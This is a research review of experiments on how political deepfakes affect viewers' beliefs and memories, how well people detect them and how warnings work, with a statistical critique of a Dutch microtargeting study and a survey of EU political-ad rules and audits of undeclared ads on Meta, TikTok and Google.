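Average results cannot show whether a deepfake harms a politician among viewers who know it is fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of viewers dismissed the Pelosi clip and kept their opinion of her, while 20 percent believed it and lowered their rating by 10 points out of 100. The average viewer would doubt the clip and the average rating would fall by 2 points, even though the clip had no effect on anyone who recognised it as fake.

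A low credibility rating also doesn't necessarily mean that viewers recognized a deepfake. In *Responses to Political Deepfakes With Varying Degrees of Deception* (2025), researchers asked 601 people to explain their reactions to three political deepfakes. When the message was plausible, people who distrusted the clip mostly thought that a real politician was being insincere, which is close to what a forger would want.

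A more believable deepfake isn't necessarily more harmful. In an experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, viewers found a realistic deepfake of a prominent Democrat more credible when its message was plausible, but an implausible message did more damage to the politician's standing. Emotion may explain part of this, since an outrageous clip could leave someone angry at a politician even after they decide it is probably false. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened viewers' emotions.

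### How well people recognise deepfakes

Guessing gets 50 percent right on average when half the clips in a test are fake. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a review that pools 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total, first appeared under the title *As good as chance*. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research on political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than guessing, even when researchers warned them or offered them a reward.

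Scores vary widely around that average. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged four videos each and got 76 percent right. They recognised 79 percent of the real videos and 72 percent of the deepfakes. Participants in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) scored 51 percent. They watched two clips before anyone mentioned deepfakes, and only then had to say whether the clips were real. People scrolling through social media are usually not looking for fakes either. Using clips from the same collection, Matthew Groh and colleagues had earlier measured 66 percent among people who knew from the start that they were looking for fakes. The participants differed too, so the 15-point gap is only a rough measure of how much being alert helps.

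Most of these experiments used fakes that are now several years old. Xue, Qian and colleagues tested newer ones in November 2025 for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). Each of 973 Americans watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5 percent of the clips correctly.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared ways of making a fake. Their 87 participants were right 60 percent of the time overall. They spotted 79 percent of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They therefore took the Veo 3 clips for real 57 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for genuine footage. This 7-point gap comes from only six Veo 3 clips, and the researchers had picked the best of several attempts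 at each, as a forger would.

Neither test used politicians or sound, either of which could change the result. Voters who have often heard a national politician may notice a wrong intonation. Familiarity does seem to help people detect deepfakes. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed British participants an AI-generated woman who spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. They were more likely to think the video was a deepfake when she sounded British, perhaps because they could hear small errors in an accent they knew well.

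People are poor judges of their own ability to spot deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants judged deepfakes less accurately than real videos but were equally confident about both. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), average confidence was 77.6 percent and average accuracy was 65.6 percent. Telling people beforehand which flaws to look for did not improve their accuracy but seemed to make them more confident.

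Xue and colleagues found milder overconfidence. Participants expected to get 62 percent right and did almost exactly that, but they ranked themselves nearly 13 places too high among 100 American adults. Those who were too certain about their answers were also more willing to share the clips with family or friends, although this is a correlation and willingness was low overall, at 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7. It still matters for organic reach, because overconfident viewers may be more likely to spread a deepfake.

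### Whether video adds anything to a false text

Early experiments gave little reason to think that deepfake videos deceive people more than other misinformation does. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. The clips were more likely to make people uncertain than to deceive them. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them on 5,750 Americans. They found the deepfakes about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. When participants later had to sort real clips from fake ones, they often dismissed a real scandal as a deepfake if it involved a politician from their own party.

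Many other experiments did not include a text version, so they cannot show whether deepfakes are more persuasive than text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, criticised the field for this and found the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are uniquely persuasive.

For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year student with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with tools available online. The deepfakes described invented but plausible scandals about Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Each of the 443 participants was given one false story between two true ones, as text, audio or video, and then said whether they remembered the event.

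*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 percent of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent after a better deepfake that the student had made with a paid service. This apparent steady rise with quality is based on small groups. If the formats had about equal numbers of participants, at most 150 people saw each, so the gap between 6 and 14 percent is at most about a dozen people.

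The effects on opinion were modest and inconsistent. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Harris by 23 percent and the audio version by 31 percent, while Murphy and colleagues report reductions of up to 20 percent. All of these figures come from survey answers given minutes after the story. For Harris, adding video of his face to his voice had no further effect. The deepfakes of McDonald did not affect voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

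Related experiments on memory have found similar results. In *Deepfake false memories*, 682 people saw false stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video, and the video did not consistently produce more false memories. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported on a larger experiment at University College Cork, where more than 2,000 people took part. Fake clips showed party leaders saying something damaging about housing, and some viewers again said they remembered the false story.

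In an experiment with 2,085 participants, however, fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only versions did not. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with 802 participants, of a deepfake, a conventionally edited video and a real video presented out of context. Participants gave the videos low credibility ratings, but the videos still created false beliefs and hurt the politician. These results suggest that video can make a lie more damaging, whether or not the video is made with AI.

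The effects of visual disinformation can also vary by topic and country. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested false claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the missing airliner MH370 on 982 Americans. Real video taken out of context was more credible than text for Ukraine, a polarising issue, but not for the airliner. AI-generated still images were no more credible than text on either topic. *False failures, real distrust* found that a fake video of a public infrastructure failure raised distrust of the government by 0.24 standard deviations among Americans but had no effect in Singapore. The American result was only just statistically significant.

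A false claim sometimes has more effect as video than as text, but nobody can yet predict when. Better generators could increase video's advantage by removing the flaws that made viewers suspicious, though growing suspicion of video in general could reduce it. *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*, a summary by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), covers 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People in the more recent studies found AI-written text more credible and were more sceptical of deepfakes and other visual fakes.

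### Warnings, fact-checks and the passing of time

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a warning can cancel the effect of a deepfake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of footage that appeared to be secretly recorded, in which John Carter, an invented local official, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. One version was a real recording of an actor. Another was a deepfake in which software had replaced his face with another actor's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

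Some participants first read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read a statement that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share of participants in the second experiment who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason. That share was 10 percent in the control group.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 90% |
| General reminder that deepfakes exist | 63% | 82% |
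| Statement that this video is a deepfake | 47% | 66% |

The specific warning worked best, but nearly half the people who received it still relied on the deepfake. The general reminder made people less willing to condemn Carter but no more likely to think the video was fake. It also weakened their trust in the real recording, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general reminders. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the percentages are rough.

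The Pelosi and Buma results are averages, but in these experiments Clark and Lewandowsky could look separately at people who accepted that the clip was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 such people (54 percent) still cited the video as a reason for thinking Carter guilty, compared with 12 percent of the control group. In a third experiment, on a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, 15 of 30 did the same.

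The stories were fictional, however, and someone who knows that John Carter doesn't exist may treat the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this may explain some of the result. Participants also had little information besides the video, whereas a real politician has a record, allies and a chance to deny the story.

Spearing and colleagues tested a fake video that closely resembles the one Storm-1516 spread about James Talarico in Texas. Both show an unknown accuser rather than the politician. In two experiments with 1,250 British adults each, participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name an invented local politician as the driver. The video increased belief that the politician was guilty, and a warning that it was a deepfake removed only part of the effect.

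In the second experiment, a voice introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Combining the damaging introduction with a warning only halved the video's effect, compared with the respectable introduction and no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike an unexplained event. Once people have been told who was driving, rejecting that claim would leave them without an explanation, so they keep relying on the accusation. If so, a campaign may do better to explain what really happened than to say only that a video is fake, although it has no alternative explanation to offer when the event never happened.

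The warning described the content as "likely to be false", so a participant who still thought the politician might be guilty was not wholly unreasonable. The warning also appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Labels on social media are easier to miss, and a platform has to identify a deepfake before it can label it.

Experiments disagree on how well fact-checks undo the damage from political deepfakes. Petrova reports that point-by-point corrections made the Pelosi and Buma clips even less believable to viewers but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and that tips on spotting false news had almost no effect. In the experiment on sex, corruption and prejudice scandals, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. The experiments used different politicians, scandals and corrections, so it is unclear why their results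 disagree.

People may also remember labels selectively. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants watched videos of Joe Biden labelled "actual" or "deepfake". They were good at remembering which statements came from deepfakes, but those who approved of Biden were worse at it than those who disapproved. This result and the steeper fall among supporters in the Pelosi and Buma experiment suggest that a politician's own voters may be the hardest to protect. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that warnings do not help people see a video's flaws for themselves, so a label works only if they trust whoever applied it.

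Time may reduce a deepfake's effects more than fact-checking does. The damage to Pelosi and Buma had mostly faded within days, whether or not people saw a fact-check. Murphy and colleagues brought back 300 of their participants a week later and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But they had told everyone the truth at the end of the first session, so their result shows that debriefing works, not that false memories fade without it. If effects do fade within days, a single deepfake released a month before an election would matter little by polling day, but one released the evening before could still influence voters.

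### What a survey cannot show about a social media feed

Survey participants cannot scroll past the clip, and researchers usually exclude those who didn't pay attention. In their first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky excluded 78 of 560 people for failing to answer a question about the end of a one-minute video they had been paid to watch. An ordinary user who sees two seconds of a clip with the sound off is far less likely to absorb it. In this respect, surveys probably overstate a deepfake's effect on the average person who comes across it.

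Other differences may lead experiments to understate how well deepfakes deceive people. In the Irish experiment, 14 percent of participants guessed that the study was about misinformation. When asked afterwards, over three-quarters identified the false story, but a third also labelled a true one false, so some of their success came from general suspicion. People relaxing with a phone have less reason to be suspicious. They may also see the same fake repeatedly, from several accounts and with approving comments. In experiments on conventionally edited videos, endorsements by other users made people more likely to believe a misleading clip.

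Some researchers try to imitate social media conditions. Vaccari and Chadwick presented their Obama clip as a YouTube video, and Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2022), in *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!*, attributed deepfakes to fake accounts of ordinary citizens. But the researchers still chose what each participant saw, whereas a real platform may never show the clip to most users.

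*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most AI-made images reached only small audiences, which suggests that it is hard to get fakes widely seen in a real campaign. The accounts that posted many of them had few followers, and accounts with large followings shared few. Experiments that show a fake to every participant leave out this difficulty, which Storm-1516 tried to overcome by using influencers.

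Reactions to deepfakes outside experiments are harder to measure. In March 2024 a news presenter shared a recording on Twitter in which Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators later found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined the 106 most liked comments and found that 82 percent distrusted the post and 9 percent trusted it. Most of the doubters objected that the story clashed with their political views, and some accepted the recording but rejected the presenter's interpretation. Their distrust is therefore weak evidence that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. The comments also exclude people who believed the recording and shared it privately without commenting.

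## The experiment that sent a deepfake to a target group

Dobber and colleagues both proposed and tested the amplification claim. Their experiment appeared online in 2020 and in print in January 2021. It seems to be the only published experiment that treats one group of voters as the target of a deepfake of a real politician. Later writers cite a finding from only 24 of its participants as evidence that targeting makes deepfakes more harmful.

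### A joke about the crucifixion

In October 2019 a Dutch survey company recruited 278 adults and asked whether they considered themselves Christian. It turned away followers of other religions and recruited extra Christians, who made up 49 percent of the sample but 31 percent of the Dutch population. Within both the Christian and non-religious groups, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either a deepfake or the original video.

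Both videos lasted 13 seconds. For the first eight, a message announced a short clip of a leading politician from the Christian Democratic party, the CDA. The last five seconds came from a television interview. In the deepfake, the politician said, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." Dobber and colleagues expected this to offend the CDA's voters, many of whom are Christian. Afterwards, participants rated the politician from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence, and rated the party from 0 to 10.

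The experiment only simulated targeting. The researchers did not use data to find viewers, and they did not deliver the video through a platform. The "microtargeted" participants were those who had said they were Christian, and they saw the same deepfake as everyone else. Because the researchers made no second deepfake for non-religious participants, the experiment tested audience selection but not tailoring. It also made targeting look easier than it is, since a foreign operator would have to guess who was Christian.

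The fake was crude, but few people recognized it as fake. Viewers rated its credibility at 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.18 for the original. Of the 84 who doubted it, only 12 wrote that someone had probably manipulated the video. Many of the others just distrusted politicians. Almost 75 percent of the people who saw the deepfake had never heard of deepfakes, a share that would probably be much lower today.

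### What the viewers thought of the politician

People who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 on average, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the original. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance. The deepfake had no significant effect on ratings of the party, which averaged 4.46 in the deepfake group and 4.76 in the other.

The table breaks down the ratings of the politician, using Dobber and colleagues' paper and its supplement. The averages for all Christians are the midpoints of published ranges. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the other published averages.

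| Group | People (deepfake, original) | Deepfake | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 144, 133 | 4.31 | 4.62 | −0.31 |
| Non-religious | 73, 67 | 4.15 | 4.62 | −0.47 |
| All Christians | 72, 66 | 4.49 | 4.60 | −0.11 |
| Christians who pray at least weekly | 41, 40 | 4.57 | 4.75 | −0.18 |
| Past CDA voters | 36, 24 | 4.89 | 4.95 | −0.06 |
| People who had not voted CDA | 107, 109 | 4.12 | 4.54 | −0.42 |
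| Past CDA voters who pray at least weekly | 14, 10 | 4.72 | 5.43 | −0.71 |
| Past CDA voters who pray less or not at all | 22, 14 | 5.00 | 4.61 | +0.39 |
| Weekly prayers who had not voted CDA | 27, 30 | 4.49 | 4.52 | −0.03 |

If the amplification claim were correct, we would expect a larger drop among Christians than among the non-religious. Instead, the drop was about four times as large among the non-religious. This result doesn't support the claim, but it isn't good evidence that targeting backfires either, because the difference between the two drops is 0.36 points with a standard error of about 0.25, and could be due to chance.

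The answers about attention also don't support the theory that a deepfake about religion holds religious people's attention better than an ordinary clip. Christians who prayed at least weekly reported watching more attentively than the non-religious, at 4.90 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale, but those who saw the original scored 4.85, almost the same as those who saw the deepfake. Their interest seems to have come from the politician rather than the joke.

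Dobber and colleagues then looked at the people they thought most vulnerable, very religious Christians who had voted for the CDA in the past five years. Fourteen of them had seen the deepfake and ten the original. The deepfake did seem to have an extra effect in this group. Ratings of the politician were 4.72 among those who saw the deepfake and 5.43 among those who saw the original, and ratings of the party were 6.07 and 7.30. In the abstract, Dobber and colleagues call these 24 people "the microtargeted group", although they had applied that term to all the Christians in the experiment.

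### Fourteen people against ten

Random assignment does not guarantee that two groups are alike. In a group of ten, one person who rates the politician two points higher raises the average by 0.2, more than a quarter of the 0.71-point gap. The researchers asked for ratings only after the video, so they could not tell whether the ten people who saw the original already liked the politician more than the fourteen who saw the deepfake.

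A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Dobber and colleagues report a probability of .04 for the politician, below the usual limit of .05. They used a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which counts gaps in both directions, gives about .08 for the same data (t = 1.84, 22 degrees of freedom), above the limit.

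A one-sided test is defensible when an effect in the other direction is impossible or of no interest. Here the deepfake could have improved opinions of the politician, since loyal voters might rally behind him when he was attacked. The other past CDA voters, who prayed less or not at all, rated him 0.39 points higher after the deepfake. That difference could also easily be chance, but it shows how much averages can vary in groups of this size.

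The result for the party looks stronger, with a p-value of about .03 on a standard two-sided test. That test assumes that opinions vary equally in both groups, but they varied much more among the ten who saw the original. A version without that assumption gives about .05, the usual threshold for significance.

With groups of fourteen and ten, an effect must be at least 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, depending on the test, for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The deepfake's effect on the whole sample was about a quarter of that. Dobber and colleagues acknowledge that they could easily have missed a real effect, but they add that if they found one, the small sample would be no reason to suspect a false alarm. This is too generous, because in a group this small, even a one-sided test would have found a gap significant only if it was at least about 0.67 points, more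 than twice the gap for the whole sample. Any significant result would therefore have looked like amplification.

The amplification claim needs an interaction test, which checks whether the deepfake's effect differed between the groups. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other is insufficient, because a small difference can put one result just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside. The paper reports no interaction test, but its averages allow a rough one. Ratings of the politician fell by 0.71 points among the 24 and by about 0.29 among everyone else, a difference of 0.42 points with a 95 percent range from about −0.4 to 1.2. For the party, the difference is 0.96 points, with a range from about −0.3 to 2.2. Both ranges include zero, so targeting may have added nothing, but a large amplification is also possible.

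The group also combines two traits, and neither had a clear effect alone. People who prayed weekly but had not voted CDA showed almost no drop, while those who had voted CDA but did not pray weekly showed a rise. The effect could require both traits, but the more combinations researchers examine, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. With five independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 23 percent. The groups here overlap, so that figure is only a guide.

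### How Dobber and colleagues read their results

Dobber and colleagues concluded that targeting can amplify a deepfake, "but for a much smaller subgroup than expected". They attribute this to Dutch politics. The Netherlands has two stricter Christian parties, the ChristenUnie and the SGP, so many very religious people may already think the CDA is not Christian enough and expect little from its politicians. Less religious CDA voters may not care much about the joke. The researchers therefore think an operator must target people who combine several characteristics.

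That hypothesis is reasonable, but if it is true, the operator's task is harder, because they have to guess both traits correctly. Dobber and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that even their own experiment "correctly microtargeted" only fourteen people. They add that a longer and better fake, shown repeatedly, could easily have larger effects.

The researchers think motivated reasoning protected the party's other voters, because past CDA voters as a whole hardly reacted to the deepfake while other people did. The later experiment on Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma found the reverse. It deserves more weight because it was far larger, although its deepfakes were political speeches rather than a joke about religion.

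Dobber and colleagues were also surprised that non-religious people who saw the deepfake rated a rival party, the populist Forum voor Democratie, 4.27 out of 10, against 3.03 among those who saw the original. This might not matter to a foreign government that wanted to weaken the Christian Democrats, but it might be a problem for one that wanted to help some other party. The researchers concluded that it is hard, if not impossible, to steer an election in a predictable way. This result may also be a false positive, because participants rated eight parties. If each of the seven rivals had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 30 percent.

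The researchers concluded that people should worry, but "more about deepfakes in general than about microtargeted deepfakes". The effect they measured across the whole sample is stronger evidence for worrying about deepfakes in general than the results from 24 people are for the claim that microtargeting amplifies the effect. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), which cites the experiment, states less cautiously that microtargeting can amplify a deepfake's damage "by enabling the spread of tailored deepfakes". However, the experiment did not choose between deepfakes to suit each participant.

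### Later experiments with AI-made presenters and voices

No published study appears to have repeated the Dutch experiment with a larger sample. A few researchers have since combined AI-made video or voices with some form of targeting, but none used a fake of a real politician.

The closest experiment is a South African study, *Synthetic Diversity* (Wack and Parry, 2025), which examined the Western Cape independence movement. The movement draws most of its support from white people, and groups aligned with it had used AI to create fictitious non-white supporters for advertisements. The researchers imitated one of these advertisements with an AI-generated presenter who read the same text as a Black man, a white man or a man from the community that South Africa officially classifies as Coloured. They recruited people online in mid-2024 and kept 875 for the analysis. About 15 percent saw no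 video.

This study tailored the messenger and kept the message the same. Across the whole sample, viewers whose presenter shared their ethnicity were not significantly warmer towards the movement than other viewers, and did not think it significantly more popular. Among Black participants, a Black presenter significantly raised estimates of the movement's popularity, but the effect on their own support fell just short of significance. Each effect accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in answers. The abstract nevertheless states that presenters of the same ethnicity are more effective, a claim whose main support, as in the Dutch study, comes from a subgroup.

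In an exploratory analysis, people who knew more about AI were more likely to suspect that AI had made the video, but this link was weaker when the presenter shared their ethnicity. If the finding holds up, a well-matched presenter might make the viewers who are best able to spot a fake less likely to do so.

Evidence is similarly lacking for voices. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents phoned 4,300 people and argued about a political topic in a male or female voice chosen at random. Whether the voice was male or female made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were.

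The strongest evidence that personalised video works comes from retail. For *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements* (2025), Kapoor and Kumar worked with an Indian seller of environmentally friendly products to send WhatsApp ads to 21,328 of its customers. One group received a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and mentioned their past purchases. Others received either a personalised picture or a general video that was the same for everyone. *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that the share of customers who clicked was 6.5 percentage points higher for the personalised video than for the general video, and 9.4 points higher than for the personalised picture.

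This experiment has two advantages over the political ones, because people saw the ads in ordinary life and the design included a general video for comparison. But clicking on an ad for cleaning products is very different from changing one's opinion of a politician. The company also had accurate records of its own customers and the ambassador's cooperation. A personal greeting from a company may seem friendly, but one from a politician in a secretly recorded scandal would reveal that the video was fake.

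Kapoor and Kumar's cost estimates are more relevant to foreign operations. They estimate that hiring a celebrity and building the digital copy costs about $120,000, and that each personalised video after that costs about $1. In the invented example for the amplification claim, twenty versions became worthwhile when each cost less than about $556. If personalised videos really cost about $1 each, expense no longer protects voters, and the question is whether fakes matched to their audience work better.

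### A larger test and the number of people it would need

The Dutch experiment compared its fake only with a genuine clip. A decisive test of targeting would compare a fake matched to its target group with the most persuasive general fake. Summerfield and colleagues report that targeted messages are rarely more effective than the single most persuasive message for the whole population, so comparing the matched fake with a weak general one would make targeting look better than it is. To find the strongest general fake, researchers would have to test many on other people beforehand.

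Participants would then go at random into five groups:

- a genuine clip of the politician
- the best general fake
- a fake matched to the viewer's own concerns
- a fake matched to somebody else's concerns
- the matched story as written text

The mismatched fake would show how much targeting errors weaken the effect. The design includes a text version because earlier studies disagree on whether video does more damage than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that it did, while Murphy and colleagues found no consistent advantage for video. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), which tested ways to present foreign-policy scenarios, found that an AI-made video moved opinion about as much as a long written version. If text worked just as well here, an operator could tailor stories without making any video.

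The researchers should also name the target groups publicly before collecting data, so that nobody can search for a responsive group afterwards. They should ask participants for their opinions before and after the video, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their chatbot experiments.

The smaller the gain the experiment has to detect, the more people it needs. By the usual statistical standards, each group needs about 15.7 divided by the square of the gain in standard deviations. The table assumes that the general fake has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the Dutch result. The last column also assumes that answers before and after the video have a correlation of 0.8, which reduces the number of people needed by 64 percent.

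| Gain from matching | In standard deviations | People per group | With a survey before the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect doubles | 0.30 | 175 | 63 |
| Half as much again | 0.15 | 698 | 252 |
| A quarter more | 0.075 | 2,791 | 1,005 |
| 5 percent more | 0.015 | About 70,000 | About 25,000 |

About 5,000 people in five groups would therefore be enough to detect a 25 percent gain, and political scientists have run much larger surveys. Detecting a 5 percent gain, which is what personal data produced in chatbot conversations, would take 50,000 people for the matched and general fakes alone. The chatbot experiments had 42,357 participants. A gain that small would hardly matter to an operator, so an experiment with 5,000 people could settle the practical question even if it detected no gain.

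Repeating the Dutch test properly would require about 350 people in each of four groups to detect an effect that is 0.3 standard deviations larger in the target group than in other people. Two of the groups would consist of very religious CDA voters. If such voters are as common as they were in the 2019 sample, after adjusting for the extra Christians in it, finding 700 would mean screening about 13,000 Dutch adults. These voters would be just as rare for an operator, who would have to find them without being able to ask people about their religion or vote.

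A second, more realistic stage could follow Velez and colleagues, who tested hidden persuasion in a chatbot that people were already using. Researchers could run their own news feed, place the fakes among ordinary posts and include everyone in the results, whether or not they saw a fake. If only 60 percent of people saw one, the average effect would shrink to 60 percent of its size, and the experiment would need about 2.8 times as many participants.

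A feed experiment would leave people deceived for weeks, and a clip that spread outside the study could harm a real politician. Dobber and colleagues told participants the truth immediately, ran their study outside an election and sent people to the party's own account of its values. A longer study could use a retired politician who agreed to take part, but voters may care less about someone who is no longer on the ballot.

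## How well advertising rules, detection and law stop such campaigns

To influence an election with deepfakes, foreign operators need a tool that will make the fake, a way to reach voters, and accounts that stay online long enough to spread it. They also need to avoid exposure until polling day. Regulators, AI companies, platforms and public agencies can each make one of these harder.

### What EU law requires of political advertisers

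The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising restricts microtargeting. Anyone who uses personal data to decide who sees an online political ad must have collected it from the people concerned, which rules out records bought from a data broker. Those people must also have explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising in particular. The targeting cannot involve profiling based on sensitive data, which in EU law includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. The same limits apply to a platform's automated delivery of the ad.

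The ban on sensitive profiling applies even when people consent. An advertiser could not lawfully profile people by religion to show the Dutch joke about the crucifixion only to Christians. The Internet Research Agency's guesses about who was Black would probably have been illegal too. But the regulation does not cover what an ad says, so a deepfake in a properly declared ad would not break it.

The EU-wide rule against foreign sponsors of political advertising applies only in the last three months before a vote, although national law may exclude them earlier. Buyers declare that they qualify and are responsible for the truth of the declaration. The seller has to demand a correction only if the declaration is "manifestly erroneous". A foreign government with a local front company would make a false declaration, and authorities can fine the company afterwards if they find it.

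Every political ad must carry a notice that names the sponsor and whoever controls it, and states the amount paid, whether the money came from outside the EU, and which groups were targeted. Very large platforms must put each ad in a public archive when it first appears and keep it there for seven years after it last runs. In the month before a vote, publishers have 48 hours to deal with complaints. These rules let journalists and rival candidates see and answer dark ads, provided the buyer has declared them political.

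### Google and Meta stop selling political ads

*The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google stopped selling political ads in the EU on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October, shortly before the EU's regulation on political advertising applied in full. TikTok had banned such ads since 2019. In *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Sours (2025), writing for Meta, blamed the regulation for "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty".

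Platforms that sell political ads have to record who bought them, while platforms that ban them have to identify them even when the buyers deny that they are political. Bans also shrink the public record, because Meta publishes spending figures only for ads it has classed as political and so publishes none for political ads that its review misses.

The bans reduced the number of political ads. Hunyadi and colleagues studied Hungary, where political advertisers spent about €10.6 million on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, 87 percent of it from actors linked to the government. By December, most of the large political advertisers had no active ads or had made their ads much less political.

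### Audits of undeclared political ads

Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) used Meta's own archive to audit its ad review in *No Embargo In Sight*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics. They examined about 30 million ads that ran in 16 EU countries in early 2024, when Meta still accepted political ads. They trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads to identify those that met Meta's definition of political.

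Advertisers had not declared 66 percent of the political ads, and Meta caught fewer than 5 percent of those, so at least 62 percent of all the political ads ran without a label. Meta caught 22.8 percent of undeclared political ads in Ireland but 3.9 percent in Hungary. Of the undeclared ads that Meta did flag as political, 60 percent did not seem to fit its own definition.

These percentages depend on the language model, which may have misclassified many ads. CNRS News reports that only about 2 percent of the ads, or 600,000, were political. If the model had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the commercial ads as political, about half of those 600,000 would be errors. The results for specific groups of ads are more reliable. For example, Meta caught 16.3 percent of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron.

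Bouchaud and colleagues also searched for ads that different pages had copied, reworded or translated from one another. They found 3,826 pro-Russian ads in France and Germany that were part of the Doppelganger operation, which Meta had already promised to monitor. The ads reached 38 million accounts between August 2023 and March 2024, with an account counted once for each ad it saw, and Meta acted on fewer than 20 percent of the ads. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* (2024) found at least 275 more in May 2024, weeks before the European Parliament election. Russian operators could therefore buy ads in EU countries for months after Meta had publicly identified their campaign.

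In Moldova, which is outside the EU, a pro-Kremlin campaign paid Meta up to €300,000 over 18 months, according to Reset Tech's *Profiting from Propaganda*. That was almost a quarter of all political ad spending on Facebook there since August 2020. The campaign began on the official page of Ilan Shor, an oligarch whom the United States later sanctioned for his ties to Russia. Meta's political ad ban would not have affected the campaign because the ban covers only EU member states, as SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* notes.

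### Reviews since the bans

Audits since October 2025 have tested whether the platforms enforce their own bans. In Hungary, Hunyadi and colleagues followed one group, the National Resistance Movement, which they describe as a proxy for Fidesz, the ruling party at the time. In Cyprus, researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) searched the platforms' archives for the names of all 753 candidates and their parties before the election of May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports their results. The table compares these results with the 2024 findings on the Russian ads.

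| Audit | Platform | Ads found | Action by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and colleagues, pro-Russian network | Meta | 3,826 | Acted on under 20 percent |
| Hunyadi and colleagues, one Hungarian group | Meta | 76 | Removed 62 percent, often late |
| Carolan, Cyprus | Meta | 2,457 | Removed under 1 percent while the ads were running |
| Carolan, Cyprus | TikTok | 887 | Removed one ad in the first 220 days |
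| Carolan, Cyprus | Google | 15, all from one advertiser | Not reported |

The Hungarian and Cypriot figures for Meta are not directly comparable, because the Hungarian one includes ads that Meta removed after they had already run. Of the 47 ads it removed, 18 had run for at least a week. One video ran in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classed 21 of them as political and 9 as non-political.

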